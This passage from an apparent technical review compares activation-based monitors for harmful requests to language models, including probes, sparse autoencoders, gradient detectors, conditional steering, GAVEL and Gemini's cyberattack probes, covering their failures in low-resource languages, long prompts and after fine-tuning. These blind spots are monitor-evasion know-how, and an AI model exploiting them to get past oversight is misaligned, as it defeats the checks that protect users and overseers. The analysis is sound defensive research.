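Datta and colleagues suggest another reason, that the detector chooses between two labels while the model chooses among a large vocabulary of tokens. Their evidence is entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the options. For questions about capitals, the entropy of Mistral-24B's first answer token rose from 0.325 in English to 1.762 in Urdu. For questions about countries, the entropy of the detector's verdict on the same model rose only from 0.300 to 0.336. But low entropy shows only that a detector is confident,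 not that it is right. The number of labels also can't be the whole explanation, because harm classification is a choice between two labels too, and Balani and Panda's probes still fell almost to chance in Amharic.

The detector may also have learned which answers tend to be right, rather than how uncertain the model is. The activations at the first answer token probably reveal which answer the model is about to give. If some countries are the correct answer much more often than others, a detector could score well from that alone. Testing it on questions whose answers never appeared in its training data would show how much this matters.

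The study also doesn't include languages such as Amharic or Yoruba, in which harm probes did worst. A direct comparison would require training a harm probe and a hallucination detector on the same model in those languages, with the same number of labelled examples.

### The same detectors trained only on English

The stability depends on training the detector in the language it is tested in. Datta and colleagues also trained it on English alone and on all five languages together. The table shows the average AUROC on capitals for the version that reads the attention output.

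| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English only | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

A detector trained on English was therefore close to guessing in Urdu, although the Urdu activations contained a usable signal. Datta and colleagues use a single score to illustrate how this can happen. In English, wrong answers score around −5 and correct ones around 5, while in Urdu, wrong answers score around 10 and correct ones around −10. The score separates wrong and correct answers almost perfectly in each language, but the English classifier gets nearly every Urdu answer wrong.

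A new threshold would not help in this example, because the order of the scores is reversed. It would not fix the real detectors either, because their AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 0.70 to 0.52. Hallucination detectors share the transfer problem of harm probes, even if they depend less on comprehension. A few thousand labelled answers in the new language solve it. These are easier to get than labelled harmful requests, because anyone with a list of capitals can check the answers automatically.

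### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a dictionary vector, and each f gives the strength of the corresponding feature. Most strengths are zero for any given token. Training needs no labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. If a feature responds to requests about weapons, a developer can use its strength as a harm score.

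In the standard design, the encoder computes each strength as

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + cᵢ)

A single feature is a linear probe with negative scores set to zero, so it can't separate harmful from harmless requests any better than the best linear probe on the same hidden state. It also depends on the base model in the same way.

The labels add another risk. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers judge a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. A label can pass that test by describing something that merely accompanies the real cause, and then fail when the data change. Moving from English to a low-resource language is a large change of this kind. The dictionary may also lack the feature a developer needs. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) cite this problem and the cost of training as reasons for not using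 sparse autoencoders in their own system.

### Detectors that use gradients

A gradient shows how a small change to each of a model's weights would change its loss on a given text. *GradSafe* (2024) describes an early detector based on gradients, which works as follows:

1. Pair the user's prompt with the answer "Sure", as if the model had agreed to help.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on this pair for a selected set of "safety-critical" weights.
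3. Compare the gradient with a reference gradient from unsafe prompts, using cosine similarity.
4. Average the similarities and flag the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold.

A second version feeds the similarities into a logistic regression trained on labelled prompts. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that cosine similarity is error-prone here because it depends on the sign of the gradient. Its method, GradCoo, ignores the sign, covers more of the model's weights, and compares each prompt with safe examples as well as unsafe ones.

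Both methods need only a few example prompts, which would be an advantage in a language with little labelled data. But they don't avoid the dependence on the base model. For one token and one weight matrix, the gradient is the product of the vector h that enters the matrix and an error signal δ that comes back from the output. The similarity of two such gradients is

cos(gradient 1, gradient 2) = cos(h₁, h₂) × cos(δ₁, δ₂)

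The published *GradSafe* score is more complicated, because it compares slices of the matrices and a real prompt has many tokens, but it is built from the same two quantities. If the model doesn't represent a Yoruba request as dangerous, it is unlikely to assign "Sure" a low probability as the answer, and the error signal will look much like that of a harmless request.

Gradient methods also need more access than a probe. The operator must have the model's weights and run a backward pass, which is not needed to answer the user.

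### Steering switched on by a score

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. In conditional steering, a detector first scores the hidden state, and the system adds the vector only if the score exceeds a threshold:

if score(h) > threshold, replace h with h + αv

Here v is a direction that leads to refusal, and α sets the size of the push. The method depends on the base model both for a score that detects the harmful request and for a push that then produces a refusal. Either step can fail in a low-resource language. In Aziz and colleagues' experiments with a few-shot classifier, Qwen answered many Amharic prompts that the classifier had flagged.

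The detection step can also be weak in English. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the detector from CAST (conditional activation steering), a 2024 method, on nine kinds of misuse. It had an average AUROC of 0.68 and flagged 60% of harmless conversations on related topics. The AUROC was 0.99 for racist content but 0.08 for tax scams, so harmless conversations nearly always scored higher than the scams. Rozenfeld and colleagues were comparing CAST with their own system and fed it whole conversations joined into a single text, so a version tuned by its developers might do better. Still, the reversed score is a reason to test the detector separately before relying on the steering.

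### Turning activations into English

Anthropic researchers developed the natural language autoencoder, which describes a hidden state in ordinary English. One language model, the verbalizer, receives the hidden state and writes a description. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor do this accurately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports that both models are first trained on hidden states paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text, because training was unstable without this step.

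Such descriptions would be attractive for multilingual monitoring, because a reviewer who can't read Amharic could read an English account of what the model represents. But the reward favours descriptions that distinguish one hidden state from others, which they can do even if some of their claims are false.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with 40 conversations. A monitor model used the generated explanations to choose between the true account of a hidden state and a rival account. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons where the rival described a different hidden state. It chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time when the rival was a fluent account with one, two or four claims changed, where guessing would give 50%.

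A harmful request can differ from a legitimate one by a single claim, as in Schwarz's matched pairs of requests about malware. Even an explanation written in English would be little help in telling these pairs apart if it reliably mentioned malware but gave almost no information about such details.

More training alone does not remove the problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that as training continues, explanations become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. A modified training method kept the gains and limited the growth in unsupported details on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether explanations reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. Results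 on all of these tests improved early in training, but some later got worse. Bazzani and Mossing also extended the method to read several layers and token positions, and reduced the number of false claims it makes.

A low-resource language would probably make false claims harder to notice. If the base model represents only the topic of an Amharic request, the verbalizer may still describe the request in fluent, specific English, because it learned to write fluent summaries. A reviewer who can't read the original can't tell which details are invented. Comparing the description with a machine translation of the request would expose some of the errors, but the reviewer could then judge the translation directly.

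### Rules over activation patterns

GAVEL, by Rozenfeld and colleagues, has the strongest published claim of language independence among these methods. It divides misuse into 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxes. A small network reads attention outputs from a range of layers and estimates which elements are present at each token. Human-readable rules then combine these elements. The rule for tax scams, for example, requires both a threat and a discussion of taxes, so an ordinary conversation about taxes does not trigger it.

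On nine kinds of misuse in Mistral-7B, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and hardly ever flagged harmless conversations on related topics. A classifier trained directly on the nine categories, using the same kind of activations, reached 0.97 with a false positive rate of 7%. GAVEL's main advantage was therefore fewer false alarms. On two general collections of harmless conversations, it flagged 0.8% of one and 8.8% of the other, and the higher rate would be far too high for a system that blocks users.

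Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the element detector on English examples and tested it on four of the nine categories in Spanish and Mandarin. The table gives detection rates.

| Category | English | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against LGBTQ people | 100% | 95% | 94% |
| Phishing | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Encouraging delusions | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Tax scams | 86% | 97% | 98% |

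The false positive rate was at most 2% in every case. Unlike most of OmniGuard's tests, this one includes harmless conversations that resemble the harmful ones. The English-trained detector and its thresholds seem to work in both other languages. Rozenfeld and colleagues infer that the elements capture abstract concepts that are stable across languages, and that developers need to write the examples in only one widely used language.

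Tests in two high-resource languages on one model are too narrow to support that conclusion. Balani and Panda's English-trained probes also worked well in Mandarin but failed in Amharic, so we would expect even a detector that fails in low-resource languages to succeed in Spanish and Mandarin.

Rules that require several elements could make the failure worse. If a detector finds each of two required elements in 95% of harmful conversations, and its misses are independent, the rule catches about 90% of them. If the rate per element falls to 60%, the rule catches 36%. GAVEL partly offsets this by counting an element as present if it appears anywhere in the conversation, which gives the detector many chances to find it. A test in Swahili or Amharic would show which effect is larger. The researchers have released their code and data, so others could run it.

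### Guard models and the claim in general

A guard model depends on its own comprehension, not the base model's. That comprehension comes from the general model it was built on and from its safety training. PolyGuard, for example, was built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained further in 17 languages. A provider can therefore choose a guard model that handles Yoruba well, retrain it without changing the assistant, and use different guard models for different languages. Safety training can also transfer to languages it didn't cover. After Verma and colleagues retrained PolyGuard on OmniGuard's training languages, it slightly outperformed OmniGuard on the mixed test sets in languages that neither had trained on.

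Relying on a separate guard model can also make detection worse. If the assistant is a large multilingual model and the guard has 7 billion parameters, the assistant may understand Yoruba much better than the guard does. A probe on the assistant would then have a better representation of the text to work from. Even semantic entropy can depend on a separate model's grasp of the language. Datta and colleagues grouped the sampled answers with LaBSE, a sentence-embedding model that must represent their meaning correctly.

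Verma and colleagues' claim is therefore right in the sense that every harm detector relies on some model that understands the request, but it would be misleading to conclude that all detectors fail on the same requests. Detectors that rely on the same base model probably do, so combining them adds little protection in a language that the model handles badly. If a probe and a second detector each miss 30% of harmful requests, together they miss 9% if their misses are independent but 30% if they miss the same requests. A guard model built on a different base model is more likely to fail independently of the probe.

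In the table, "not examined" means that cross-language tests may exist but are not part of this comparison.

| Method | What it reads | What must understand the request | Evidence across languages | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probe | Hidden states | Base model | Extensive; weak in several low-resource languages | Activations |
| Internal hallucination detector | Activations at the first answer token | Base model, perhaps less fully | Five languages; stable on factual questions if trained in the language | Activations |
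| Answer-only hallucination detector | Repeated answers | Base model, perhaps less fully; sometimes a sentence-embedding model | Five languages; less accurate | Outputs; token probabilities for semantic entropy |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Hidden states | Base model | Not examined | Activations |
| Gradient detectors | Gradients for a prompt paired with "Sure" | Base model | Not examined | Weights and a backward pass |
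| Conditional steering | Hidden states, which it then changes | Base model, for detection and for refusal | Gains in low-resource languages, uneven between models | Reading and changing activations |
| Natural language autoencoder | Hidden states | Base model; the verbalizer must describe them correctly | Not examined | Activations and two further models |
| GAVEL | Attention outputs | Base model | English, Spanish and Mandarin only | Activations |
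| Guard model | Text | Guard model | Depends on its base and training languages | Text only |

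## Reports from systems in use

Most of the experiments so far used open-weight models and benchmark prompts. A company that runs an activation classifier in its product can test it on a much larger model and on real traffic, but it decides which results to publish. The fullest public account comes from Kramár and colleagues, who developed probes for Gemini at Google DeepMind.

### Finding requests for help with cyberattacks

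The probes in the study flag requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Attackers and defenders ask about the same software flaws, so many harmless requests in this area are hard to tell from harmful ones (hard negatives). For example, a student may ask how attackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

Each probe reads one layer in the middle of the model. The researchers trained it on only 3,175 examples, none of them long, and deliberately tested it on different material. They set the threshold using ordinary harmless prompts that included no coding questions, but the harmless prompts in the test were all about coding.

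They set each threshold by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. The false positive rate on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks 5, and the false positive rate on harmless security questions 2. They chose these weights because they almost never want to flag an ordinary request and because attacks are rare.

### Short attacks in very long prompts

Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several code repositories. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on such long inputs by placing a harmful request before, after or between repositories of ordinary code. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99.13% of these attacks, because the harmless code dominates the average.

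An attention probe might seem immune, since it learns to give suspicious tokens more weight. But its weights have to add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·yᵢ)

Here yⱼ is the token's hidden state after a small network has processed it, and q is a learned vector. Suppose a request contains 20 suspicious tokens, and exp(q·yⱼ) is 400 times as large for each of them as for an ordinary token. The suspicious tokens get 94% of the total weight in a 500-token prompt, but 0.9% in a 900,000-token prompt.

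The attention probe trained on short prompts rarely flagged long ones. It missed 87.88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the miss rate to 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much. The hidden states of long prompts don't fit into the accelerators' memory, so the training system has to keep moving them in and out.

Anthropic's researchers had proposed a cheaper solution in their work on reusing a model's representations. They train an ordinary linear probe and then keep a running average of its token scores:

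running score = ½ × current token's score + ½ × previous running score

The prompt's score is the highest value that the running score reaches, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt no longer lowers it. In Google's tests, this method missed 1.73% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts and 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. The current token makes up half of the running score, so one or two alarming words may push it over the threshold.

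The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments requires more sustained evidence. For each window of ten consecutive tokens, it averages the token scores vⱼ using attention weights αⱼ, and then it takes the highest average:

score = maximum over all windows of ( Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ )

The probe computes each sum over only the ten tokens in a window, so a million tokens of code elsewhere can't dilute it. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks, although its training data contained no long prompts.

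Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because each additional window is another chance for one. A 900,000-token prompt has 90,000 windows that don't overlap. If their errors were independent, keeping the false alarm rate for the whole prompt at 1% would require a rate of about one in nine million per window. One design that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts, while the selected probe flagged 1.23%.

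| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Short harmless security questions flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 11.41% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 16.78% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 10.07% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, long training | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 7.04% | 2.38% |
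| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 6.71% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 14.09% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 20.85% | 6.71% | 2.21% |

The weighted error covers all nine test sets, including some not shown in the table. The two Gemini models in the last rows received the same requests as text, with an instruction to classify them.

The selected probe detects long attacks nearly as well as the attention probe with resource-intensive training. The researchers had 436 long attacks left after removing those that overlapped with the training data, so the gap between the probes' miss rates, 1.34% and 3.03%, is seven prompts at most. Some text classifiers also do poorly on long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three language models tested, missed 55.41% of the long attacks.

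An automated search led to similar designs. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their results, generated about 2,500 probe designs. The best one also relies on a maximum and had a weighted error of 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues describe it as trained only on short prompts. This is true of its weights, but the search used some long prompts to compare designs.

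### Comparing the probes with language models

In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the language models Flash and Pro both do better than every probe. This contradicts their statement that one probe, a variant of the selected design with a weighted error of 2.50%, outperforms all the language models.

The claim may be left over from an earlier draft, in which a missed attack had a weight of 1 instead of 5. With those weights, two versions of the selected design have the lowest errors, at 0.87% and 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But the variant said to beat all the language models has an error of 0.95%, which is still higher than Pro's.

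The ranking therefore depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. With the earlier weights, the plain attention probe tied with Pro at 0.94% even though it missed 92.21% of the long attacks. The published totals are also hard to check, because applying the stated weights directly to the nine published error rates gives 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, not 2.04% and 2.64%. The published totals must therefore involve some further step, though Flash has a lower total than the selected probe in both calculations.

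The results indicate that a probe can come close to a capable language model on this task at what the researchers estimate is less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. A provider that ran Flash on every request would catch more multi-turn attacks than with the probe, but it would also flag twice as many harmless security questions.

All of these tests use text, and Kramár and colleagues give no results by language, so the study doesn't show how well Google's probes work on images or in a language such as Swahili. The researchers say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but they don't report detection or false positive rates from the live system.

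### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A provider doesn't have to choose between a probe and a language model. In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the rest on. The rule uses two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

- If the probe's score is at or below t₀, let the request through.
- If it is at or above t₁, flag the request.
- If it lies in between, let the language model decide.

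Kramár and colleagues found a cascade of their selected probe and the language model Flash that made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone. The cascade can do better because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong, particularly when the probe's score is very high or very low. To find good thresholds, they start by sending every request to the language model. They then reassign requests to the probe from both ends of the score range, beginning with those that add the least error. Some of these reassignments reduce the error.

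The reported savings vary. The best cascade sends 8% of requests to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. The researchers put the cost at about one fiftieth of running Flash on every request, which would fit either share only if the forwarded requests were shorter than average. The savings are large by any of these figures, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain because the researchers plotted the cascades' results on the same test data they used to compare thresholds, and the error bars of most settings overlap.

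Anthropic's researchers had earlier tested a cascade that, according to Kramár and colleagues, kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone. The probe in Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reads activations from every layer instead of one. Google's team stores one layer's hidden states on disk so that it can try new probe designs quickly. Storing every layer's would take many times as much space, so Anthropic's researchers recommend recomputing them during training.

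A cascade does not correct for a probe that scores harmful requests in some languages too low. In the earlier example, harmful requests score 3 on average in English and 1 in languages A and B, with a standard deviation of 1. If t₀ is 1, the cascade lets 2.3% of harmful English requests through without a second check, but 50% of those in the other two languages. The second-stage language model never receives these requests, even if it would classify them correctly. A provider could lower t₀ for such languages, or send all requests in them to the language model and lose the compute the cascade saves on them.

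### Counting errors in live traffic

Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% is one of the few figures from production traffic. Even if every refused request was harmless, the false positive rate would be only about 0.05%. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed.

Misses are hard to count in live traffic because nobody labels the requests that the classifier doesn't flag. In the opening example of 100,000 requests, 10 of the 98,911 unflagged requests are harmful, so reviewers would have to read nearly 10,000 of them, on average, to find one miss. In a language with few users, they might not find any. A provider can instead run labelled test requests through the live system in each language. This takes less work but only measures misses on the kinds of requests that the testers thought of.

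An overall rate can also hide problems in a language with little traffic. If 0.1% of all traffic is in Amharic and the system flags 20% of that traffic, those flags add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall flag rate. Even if they are all false alarms, the overall false-alarm rate could stay within 0.05%.

### Personal data in English and Japanese

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) covers a deployed system and compares results across languages, although the classifier detects personal data, not harmful requests. Its probes find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. Rakuten is a Japanese technology company. Goodfire sells tools for interpreting models, and the results are its own.

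The probes read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller open-weight model that processes the same messages alongside the model that answers the user. Goodfire calls this a sidecar model. The system splits each message into chunks of at most 128 tokens and classifies every token separately, so averaging over a long message doesn't hide a phone number. According to Goodfire, short chunks also help because hidden states grow in magnitude over a long text, which can make a probe less reliable.

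Rakuten could not use its customers' personal data for training, so Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. Goodfire compared probes on ordinary hidden states with probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder. Rakuten deployed an autoencoder probe that uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. This probe lost less accuracy than the hidden-state probes when tested on real messages instead of synthetic ones.

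Goodfire reports an F1 of 96% for this classifier, compared with 51% when it prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data and answer in text. It also says the classifier cost 10 to 500 times less than larger language models with similar accuracy. But a fine-tuned text classifier, smaller than Llama, found as many items exactly and more partially, so good results here did not require reading activations. Goodfire argues for reading them because developers can add more probes to the same sidecar model at almost no cost.

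The autoencoder version did better than the ordinary probes in Japanese and in a mix of Japanese and English, but not in English alone. Goodfire gives these results only as plots. The results cover only synthetic messages, so they don't show how either version performs on real Japanese messages. The Japanese test also used a different version of Llama and a different autoencoder.

The result is still compatible with the theory of usable information, because the autoencoder learned its features from unlabelled English and Japanese text, and those features may be easier for a small classifier to use. They may not help it detect harmful requests in Amharic, because such requests vary more between languages than email addresses do, and far less Amharic than Japanese text exists online.

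### Rechecking a probe after the model changes

A new base model needs a new probe. It is less clear whether a smaller update does too, because the updated model has the same layers and the old probe still produces a score. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether that score remains reliable.

One researcher trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. Some updates only quantized the model, lowering the precision of its numbers. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only small matrices added to the existing weights. Repeating the tests across several layers and training samples gave 2,520 comparisons.

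Quantization lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of comparisons, depending on the type of quantization. After fine-tuning, the AUROC fell that much in 43% to 54% of comparisons, and in 13.75% it ended up below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. The worst results came from fine-tuning a model that was already quantized.

| Task of the probe | Comparisons with an AUROC loss of at least 0.05 | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection rate at 1% false positives |
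|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 57.14% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.87% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes requests | 20.95% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe requests against safe ones that sound alike | 7.94% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

The table combines all types of update. For high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but the detection rate at 1% false positives fell by almost 12 percentage points. A provider that rechecks only the AUROC after an update could easily miss the drop in detection.

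Many of the comparisons differ only in the layer or the training sample, so they are not independent, and both models are small. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a probe would fail on Gemini or Claude. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is more robust, because it appears in both models and holds under stricter and looser definitions of a large loss.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. The information was still in the hidden states but along a different direction, much as with hallucination detectors trained in English and applied to Urdu. Duan also reports a repair that needs no labels, which realigns the updated model's activations so that the old probe can read them. It worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. If this holds for larger models, keeping a probe up to date will take little work, provided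 that someone notices when its performance drops.

Rakuten avoids much of this work because its probes read a separate sidecar model. They keep working when Rakuten updates its main model, as long as it leaves the sidecar unchanged. A provider that probes its main model has to recheck its probes after every fine-tuning run. It should check them in every language it serves, because fine-tuning on English data could shift the scores in other languages while leaving the English scores intact.

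### From a score to an alarm

To turn a score into an alarm, a provider has to set a threshold and be confident that it won't flag too many harmless requests. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audited this step on four benchmarks. None of them involves a deployed system, but providers face the same problem.

The audit sets each threshold on harmless examples that played no part in training, and requires 95% confidence that the false positive rate stays within a budget. This takes a minimum number of examples. Suppose the budget is α and the developer places the threshold at the highest score among m harmless examples. The threshold is too low only if all m examples happen to fall outside the top-scoring share α of harmless inputs, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping that probability at or below 5% requires

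m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

Setting a threshold for a 5% false-positive budget requires at least 59 independent harmless examples. One benchmark, in which agents operate business software through a browser, had only 23, so Gao set no threshold for it, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.87.

The other three benchmarks had enough examples to set a threshold. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, a classifier that combined activations with word statistics had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of high-stakes inputs at the 5% budget. Word statistics alone detected 38% and activations alone 50%, so adding activations improved detection. Another combined classifier, which predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, had an AUROC of 0.935 and a detection rate of 72%.

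The 64% detection rate is partly due to a cautious threshold. Gao had only 69 harmless examples and had to set the threshold at the highest score among them. The false positive rate on the test was 0.7%, far below the 5% allowed. With more examples, Gao could have set a lower threshold and would probably have detected more.

The opposite error occurred on the fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent carries out instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. A threshold meant to keep false alarms within 10% produced them on 14 of 75 tasks, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that so many false alarms would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the tasks used to set the threshold and the test tasks came from the same distribution. The threshold failed to hold even within one benchmark, so a provider can hardly assume that a threshold set on one group of users will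 hold for another.

Part of the difficulty on AgentDojo lies in how the audit counts. The agent attempted each task ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for that task. If each check has a false positive rate p and the errors are independent, the rate over n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten independent checks and 64% over twenty. Gao chose to run each task ten times, and a system that runs each task once would have fewer false alarms. The same calculation applies to a provider that runs a probe after every turn of a conversation. If one alarm is enough to interrupt the user, the provider has to limit the false-alarm rate per conversation.

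Gao concludes that none of the four settings supports a valid alarm policy. That verdict is strict because it requires a detection rate of at least 80%, which is a chosen cutoff, and counts procedural gaps against a monitor, such as a test size not fixed in advance. The AgentDojo test also fell two cases short of its own minimum of 40 attacks. The formula for m is harder to dismiss. It requires at least 299 independent harmless examples to certify a false positive rate of 1%, and 5,990 to certify Anthropic's 0.05%. If a language needs its own threshold, a provider has to collect that many harmless requests in that language.

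## Who can read the activations of a proprietary model

Only the provider of a proprietary model, or someone the provider gives access to, can run a probe on it. A hospital with many Amharic-speaking patients could collect a few hundred harmless requests in Amharic, but it couldn't use them to set the probe's threshold. It would need the probe's score for each request, and the provider computes those scores on its own servers. Verma and colleagues describe OmniGuard as inapplicable to closed-source models for this reason, but the restriction doesn't apply to providers such as Google and Anthropic, which run probes on their own models.

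### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access from grey-box access, which covers some internal information, and white-box access, which covers all of it, including the weights. These categories are too broad for discussing probes, because grey-box access can mean anything from token probabilities to activations.

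| What an outsider receives | What it is enough for |
|---|---|
| Text of the answers | Counting refusals; running a guard model |
| Token probabilities | Some answer-only detectors, such as semantic entropy |
| Flags or scores from the provider's probe | Checking that probe on labelled requests |
| Hidden states | Training and running a new probe |
| Gradients | Running gradient detectors |
| Weights | Computing hidden states and gradients without the provider's help |

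The text of the answers is not enough to check a probe, because when a service refuses a request, the customer can't tell whether a classifier flagged it or the model itself declined. Casper and colleagues make the same point about input and output filters, which outsiders can't study separately from the rest of a black-box system. In low-resource languages, a model may refuse many harmless requests on its own, as Qwen did in Yoruba, and a customer might wrongly blame the probe.

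Token probabilities reveal a little more. The model computes them from the last token's hidden state at the final layer, so they carry some information about that state. But services that return them usually do so only for the few most likely tokens, and users still can't see the activations of the middle layers, where probes often work best.

Checking a probe requires less access than building one. An auditor who has labelled Amharic requests and the probe's score for each can compute the AUROC and see whether a different threshold would help, without access to hidden states. If the provider shares only which requests the probe flagged, the auditor can still compute the detection rate and false positive rate at the current threshold. The auditor needs hidden states only to find out whether a better probe is possible, because that requires training new probes on Amharic examples at several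 layers.

Customers of a proprietary model normally get little beyond its outputs, and even professional assessors rarely get much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties often have only black-box access through an API (the interface through which programs use the model), granted at the developer's discretion, and that access to internals is "currently highly limited". Some services let customers modify the weights without seeing them. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fine-tuning service. Customers who fine-tune a model this way still receive only text from it, so they can't train a probe.

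A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has none of these problems. It can store the hidden states of any layer, train a probe on Amharic requests and choose the threshold itself. It also decides when to update the model, so the probe won't deteriorate without warning. But it needs hardware that can run the model, and the weights of Llama-3.3-70B alone take up about 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. If the hospital instead rents the same model from a hosting company that returns only text, it has no more access to the activations than it would with a proprietary model.

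### Why providers withhold hidden states

Providers have the strongest reasons to protect the weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights of leading models as massive capital investments that may also have dangerous uses. Even without the weights, the length of a hidden state vector shows how wide the model is, and a full set of hidden states shows how many layers it has. A competitor could also train its own model to reproduce the hidden states.

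Some combinations of internal values give away the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues warn that an outsider may be able to reconstruct parameters from activations and the product of those activations with the weights. Suppose a weight matrix W turns an input vector x of 8,192 numbers into an output z = Wx. Someone who sees both x and z for 8,192 tokens can put the inputs side by side in a matrix X and the outputs in a matrix Z. If the inputs are linearly independent, then

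W = Z X⁻¹

A text of about 6,000 words has enough tokens for this calculation. The hidden states of a single layer are not enough, because they supply only one side of the equation. Casper and colleagues conclude that keeping the weights secret is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a model, since a small subset of weights is unlikely to help anyone, while values other than weights might. They suggest letting the developer object to a particular request from an auditor and having someone else decide.

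Hidden states also raise a privacy problem. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the text can be recovered from them, so a provider that gave an auditor the hidden states of real requests would in effect hand over its users' conversations, even if it deleted the text. Sending a customer the hidden states of its own requests is less of a problem, since the customer already knows what it wrote. But many providers put their own instructions before the customer's text, and the hidden states of later tokens depend on those instructions too.

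Access to internals also makes it easier to find inputs on which a system fails, which helps attackers as well as auditors.

The volume of data is also large. One layer produces 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each, or about 16 KB, per token. The table gives the approximate sizes for a request of 10,000 tokens to a model with 80 layers.

| Data | Size |
|---|---|
| English text of the request | 40 KB |
| Hidden states, all layers | 13 GB |
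| Hidden states, one layer | 164 MB |
| Hidden state of the last token, one layer | 16 KB |
| One score per token | 40 KB |
| One score for the request | 4 bytes |

A provider that returned one layer's hidden states for every token in a million such requests a day would have to send 164 TB daily. That is a good reason not to export them all, although the probes that work best on long inputs need every token. Providers also withhold the last token's hidden state, which takes up less space than the request, so data volume doesn't explain that decision. The provider would still have to build and maintain a way to extract it from a serving system designed to discard it, but that work alone would probably not stop a provider from selling access to it if protecting the model and its users were not a concern.

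### Returning only scores

Because a score is much smaller than the hidden states it is computed from, a provider could run classifiers supplied by customers or auditors next to the model and send only the scores outside its servers. A linear probe for this model is only about 16 KB.

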